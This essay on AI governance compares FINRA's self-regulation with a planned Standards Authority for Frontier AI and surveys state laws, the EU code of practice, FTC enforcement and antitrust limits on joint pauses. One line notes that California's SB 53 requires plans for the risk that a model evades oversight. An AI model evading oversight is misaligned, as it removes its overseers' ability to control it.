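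Expulsion therefore puts a firm out of most of the brokerage business. In 2018, FINRA expelled 16 firms and barred 386 people from working for any member. It can also fine members. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, partly for giving customers misleading information. In terms of the simple model of joining and cheating, Congress made the benefit of membership, B, nearly as large as the broker's whole business, and a member that cheats risks losing all of B.

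The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished, and can discipline FINRA itself. Courts may now require this supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private body probably cannot hold so much government power unchecked.

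Critics say FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, who thinks some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises law firms in investment disputes. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokers as "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG counted at least 13 firms that deserved the label. SLCG's clients may benefit from criticism of brokers, but SLCG based its count on public records.

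### From Hassabis's proposal to a private authority

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would set benchmarks that determine which models count as "frontier" and test those models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

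Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic instead preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, like the one that regulates aviation. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

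The White House soon began to consider a federal version that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped to develop. It would report to the SEC. Kahn's claim that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and supervise them overlooks other industries. For example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves reliability standards that a private organisation writes for the American electricity grid. The SEC's authority concerns securities, so a body that could keep an AI model off the market would almost certainly need a new statute.

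The federal plan then stalled. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead privately. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that their talks had begun before Amodei called in September for companies to coordinate on testing and audits. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September.

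Later that month The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The press had not reported a launch by early December.

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned in September 2026 |
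|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal securities law | None |
| Members | Nearly every broker that deals with the public | Undecided, with three founding companies |
| Main tasks | Writing rules, licensing brokers, examining firms and punishing breaches | Setting standards for testing models, reporting incidents, carrying out earlier promises and certifying auditors |
| Funding | Members | Mostly industry, in Hassabis's proposal |
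| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not announced |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None |

Some of the planned tasks would fill gaps in existing promises. The Joint Commitment of September 2026 requires each signatory to have an outside auditor but does not specify who qualifies, so a body that certified auditors would be useful even if it did nothing else. It would need strict rules on conflicts of interest. For example, 李 lists Beth Barnes, founder of METR, among the possible scientific advisers, and METR might itself want certification.

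The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models directly. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

The largest difference from FINRA is that a company could ignore the AI authority and stay in business. INPO has considerable power over nuclear plants even though membership is voluntary, but it has the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator. The founders of the AI authority have not named any insurer, customer or cloud provider that would require its approval.

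The authority would also need guaranteed access to models. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. They want companies to promise money and access together for several years, so that neither can be quietly withdrawn. The access would include systems that only the companies' own staff use. Their proposal would remedy a weakness in Hassabis's plan, which provides for review only in the last 30 days before release.

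### Would the founders shut out smaller rivals?

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Companies that write the rules can choose rules that are cheap for them and expensive for their rivals. For example, a hypothetical $20 million set of tests would cost a company earning $20 billion a year 0.1% of its revenue, but would cost one earning $200 million 10%.

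Rule-writers have abused this power before. In 1980 makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, kept plastic conduit out of a private fire-safety association's model code by recruiting about 230 people to join the association and vote against allowing it. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies were not immune from competition law, even though many state and local governments routinely adopted the code.

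Hassabis replies that his framework would exempt every model below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. Any organisation could enter the top class by building a good enough model. This largely answers the worry about small companies that do not compete at the frontier. It is less help to a fast-growing company, which would face the full cost just as it became a serious rival to the founders. The authority would also set the benchmarks that determine when a model enters the top class.

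Open-weight developers have a further complaint, that they might have to follow rules they had no part in writing. 李 reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, but that the standards could apply to them later. Giving them seats on the board, as Hassabis suggested, would help, and so would fees that rise with revenue.

Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep industry money away from whoever defines "safe" and "tested". Companies would pay only for shared testing equipment and software, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations. This separation would also make it harder for the founders to write lenient rules for themselves, which may be the greater danger. Nguyen and colleagues compare a company-funded body to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, whose fees came from the issuers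 of the securities they rated.

### Frameworks required by California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A start-up below the revenue limit has lighter duties.

Each large developer must publish a framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company:

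- sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and tests whether a model has reached them;
- reduces the risks and uses outside assessors;
- protects the model's weights;
- manages the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight.

The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent danger to life. Staff who report dangers have legal protection from retaliation.

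SB 53 therefore makes a company's promises legally binding but lets the company decide most of what it promises. The law allows changes like Anthropic's February 2026 revision, which weakened its promise to pause, if the company publishes its reasons. A vague framework may also be easier to comply with than a precise one. The law is more useful for disclosure, since a developer can no longer decline to publish a framework, as some Seoul signatories did.

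The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. If the state had a 50% chance of discovering a breach, the fine would deter a company only from breaches that saved it less than $500,000. Delaying an important model could cost far more. Embarrassment or a lawsuit probably deters the largest developers more than the fine does.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a framework, but gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators dropped this ban, the Act's main limit on how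 dangerous a released model could be, when they brought the law closer to California's.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. If Congress or the courts overrode these two laws and no federal law replaced them, the frameworks would become voluntary again.

### The European code of practice

The European Union combines a binding law with an optional code. Its AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document their models and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these requirements.

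The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* details how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts drafted it with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter asks developers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework, begin assessing risks while a model is still in development, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release.

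A company that declines to sign the code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. A signatory can point to the code, and the Commission said it would focus on checking whether signatories followed it. Signing therefore reduces legal work and uncertainty. Signing the White House commitments could not bring this benefit because there was no comparable law behind them.

About two dozen companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers did not sign either.

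Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework and missed the deadline, but it later signed the code. This suggests that legal advantages can persuade a company that did not keep a political promise. Meta did publish a framework after Seoul but refused to sign the code, perhaps because the code's detailed promises would be easier to enforce.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company earning $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. This is a much larger deterrent than California's, although the Commission also has to find and prove the breach.

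### Punishing false promises

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also break the law if it keeps telling the public that it honors the promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, whether or not a statute mentions AI. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) lists recent examples, including DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" but, according to the FTC, had not tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes for advertisers, so it has an interest in arguing that such schemes work better with law behind them.

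The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and can then fine the company for breaking the order. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order after the agency accused it of breaking its own privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating it. The order in effect turned a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but the fine came seven years later.

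The FTC has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The inquiries do not establish that either company deceived anyone.

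The FTC might struggle to punish a broken promise about research, because a statement is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A business that buys access to a model cares whether the model is secure, but might not care how the developer supervises experiments that never reach customers. SB 53 more directly forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

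Enforcement of this kind gives companies an incentive to promise less. It is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise to "test every model before staff use it widely" than a promise of "robust" controls, which is what the Joint Commitment offers. Laws against false promises therefore work best alongside a duty to publish specific promises.

California's suit against OpenAI takes another approach. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state sued on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That argument does not depend on whether OpenAI had promised to be careful, so a company could not avoid a similar claim by not publishing a safety framework. The suit also concerns an internal test, so similar claims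 could reach research as well as products.

Voluntary standards can still matter in such cases. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) notes that a company accused of negligence can offer its compliance with a widely accepted standard as evidence that it acted reasonably, although the court need not treat this as decisive. The plaintiff can also point to a standard that the company ignored. Courts have no long-established standard to consult on how companies should isolate AI agents during dangerous tests. The planned authority could provide one, and the risk of negligence suits might then give its members more reason to follow it than any penalty the authority could impose.

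### What competitors may agree to do

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, courts treat the plainest cases, such as price fixing, as automatically illegal. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. A company that loses in court can owe the people it injured three times their losses, so even a small risk can make its lawyers cautious.

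The following table ranks possible AI safety agreements roughly from safest to riskiest.

| Agreement between AI companies | Likely risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a test that anyone may use | Low | Each company still decides what to build and when to release it |
| Warn one another about attacks or dangerous behaviour | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans | The information helps them improve security without coordinating sales |
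| Certify companies that meet a safety standard | Moderate | The standard may exclude rivals unfairly |
| Refuse to deal with uncertified companies | High | Courts may see a boycott |
| Stop training or delay releases together | High | Customers lose the products that competition would have brought them |

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect rivals that copy their models' outputs. Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on that arrangement. He said his team wanted a strong American AI industry without unlawful information-sharing and collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*.

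A joint pause is riskier under competition law than a shared test because the companies would be agreeing to compete less. Anthropic has raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that competition law might prevent one. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for limiting competition. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The court held that the Sherman Act does not allow an industry to decide that competition itself is unreasonable.

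Agreements to slow research can also break competition law. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced pollution, and the companies settled. AI developers could fairly argue that a pause is different because it would delay something dangerous rather than a safety improvement, but they would have to persuade a court, possibly in a lawsuit brought by a competitor or customer.

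A narrow agreement would have a better chance in court. Courts allow some restrictions that are subordinate to a useful collaboration and reasonably necessary for it. *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* reports that state attorneys general have asked the federal government to clarify this doctrine. For example, companies jointly repairing a flaw found in all their models might agree not to release them until the repair was ready. An open-ended agreement to stop building better models would be much harder to defend.

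In December 2024 the FTC and DOJ withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in place for more than 20 years, leaving companies with less guidance. *FTC, DOJ Mulling New Competitor Collaboration Guidelines* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the agencies planned replacements, and *Antitrust Agency Insights* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) describes the public inquiry they opened in February 2026.

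Companies have safer routes in the meantime. They can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan, though its answer does not bind private plaintiffs. They can lobby together for a law that requires a pause. Each can also decide alone to slow down and say so publicly. Anthropic's policy of matching careful competitors is an example. A public statement that invited rivals to make a deal would be riskier.

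Federal supervision would also help with competition law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that brokers on the New York Stock Exchange could fix their commissions without breaking competition law, because Congress had put the SEC in charge of deciding whether to allow this. Hassabis wanted his federally overseen body to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. A private authority that coordinated a slowdown would not have the same protection.

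It might not even have the limited protection that Congress gave standards bodies in 2004. That law makes courts apply the rule of reason to their standard-setting and can reduce the damages they owe. It does not extend to the companies that take part, and it covers only bodies with open and balanced procedures like those in the OMB circular. The founders therefore have a legal reason, as well as a political one, to give their rivals a vote.

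### Private standards or legislation

Mueller and Yoo make one of the fullest cases for leaving standards in private hands. They compare private standards with government as it works in practice, and concede that an ideal regulator would do better. Government rules for technology can be wrong and slow to change. In the 1990s, for example, the American government promoted an encryption chip that let the police decrypt communications, until a researcher found serious flaws in it. Private standards can compete, and the better one may win, as Wi-Fi did against Bluetooth for connecting computers to local networks.

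Manufacturers gain by using the same Wi-Fi and electrical plug standards as everyone else. Companies often get no such advantage from following rules that restrain AI research. Mueller and Yoo accept that some standards impose costs without an immediate benefit, and rely on three pressures to make companies adopt them: the threat of regulation, existing liability law, and public anger at companies that choose a weak standard over a better one.

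Their opponents want the law to do more. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group ARI, argues that standards must be mandatory and enforceable and that the government must have the final say over them. ARI points out that developers have retreated from their own safety commitments. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understands the practical argument for a voluntary model but says "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one.

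The older cases give each side some support. Medical journal editors got thousands of trials registered before Congress required it, which counts against the view that only law can change research. But companies posted far more of their results on the register after the law required them to. Responsible Care is harder for Mueller and Yoo to explain, because American chemical companies faced regulators, lawsuits and public anger, and studies still found no clear benefit from outside certification.

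In AI, public anger may be the least dependable of the three pressures. Meta and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment, but neither is a founder of the planned authority. If the authority publishes stricter rules and the two companies don't join, Mueller and Yoo would expect the public to punish them. But most people may not know that the two schemes exist, and Nvidia's main customers are companies that need its chips.

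Legislation also faces a difficulty, because nobody yet knows how to write a good test for every serious danger. Nguyen and colleagues say there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that the people best able to develop one increasingly work for the companies. A statute that specified today's tests could soon be useless. Congress can avoid this by requiring companies to join a supervised private body, disclose information and admit inspectors, while leaving the body to update the tests. This arrangement is compatible with ARI's demands as long as the government can reject what the body writes.

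The electricity grid shows why Bengio wants a timetable. American power companies began writing shared, voluntary reliability standards in 1968. In August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that companies had broken several of the standards. Congress made such standards enforceable two years later.
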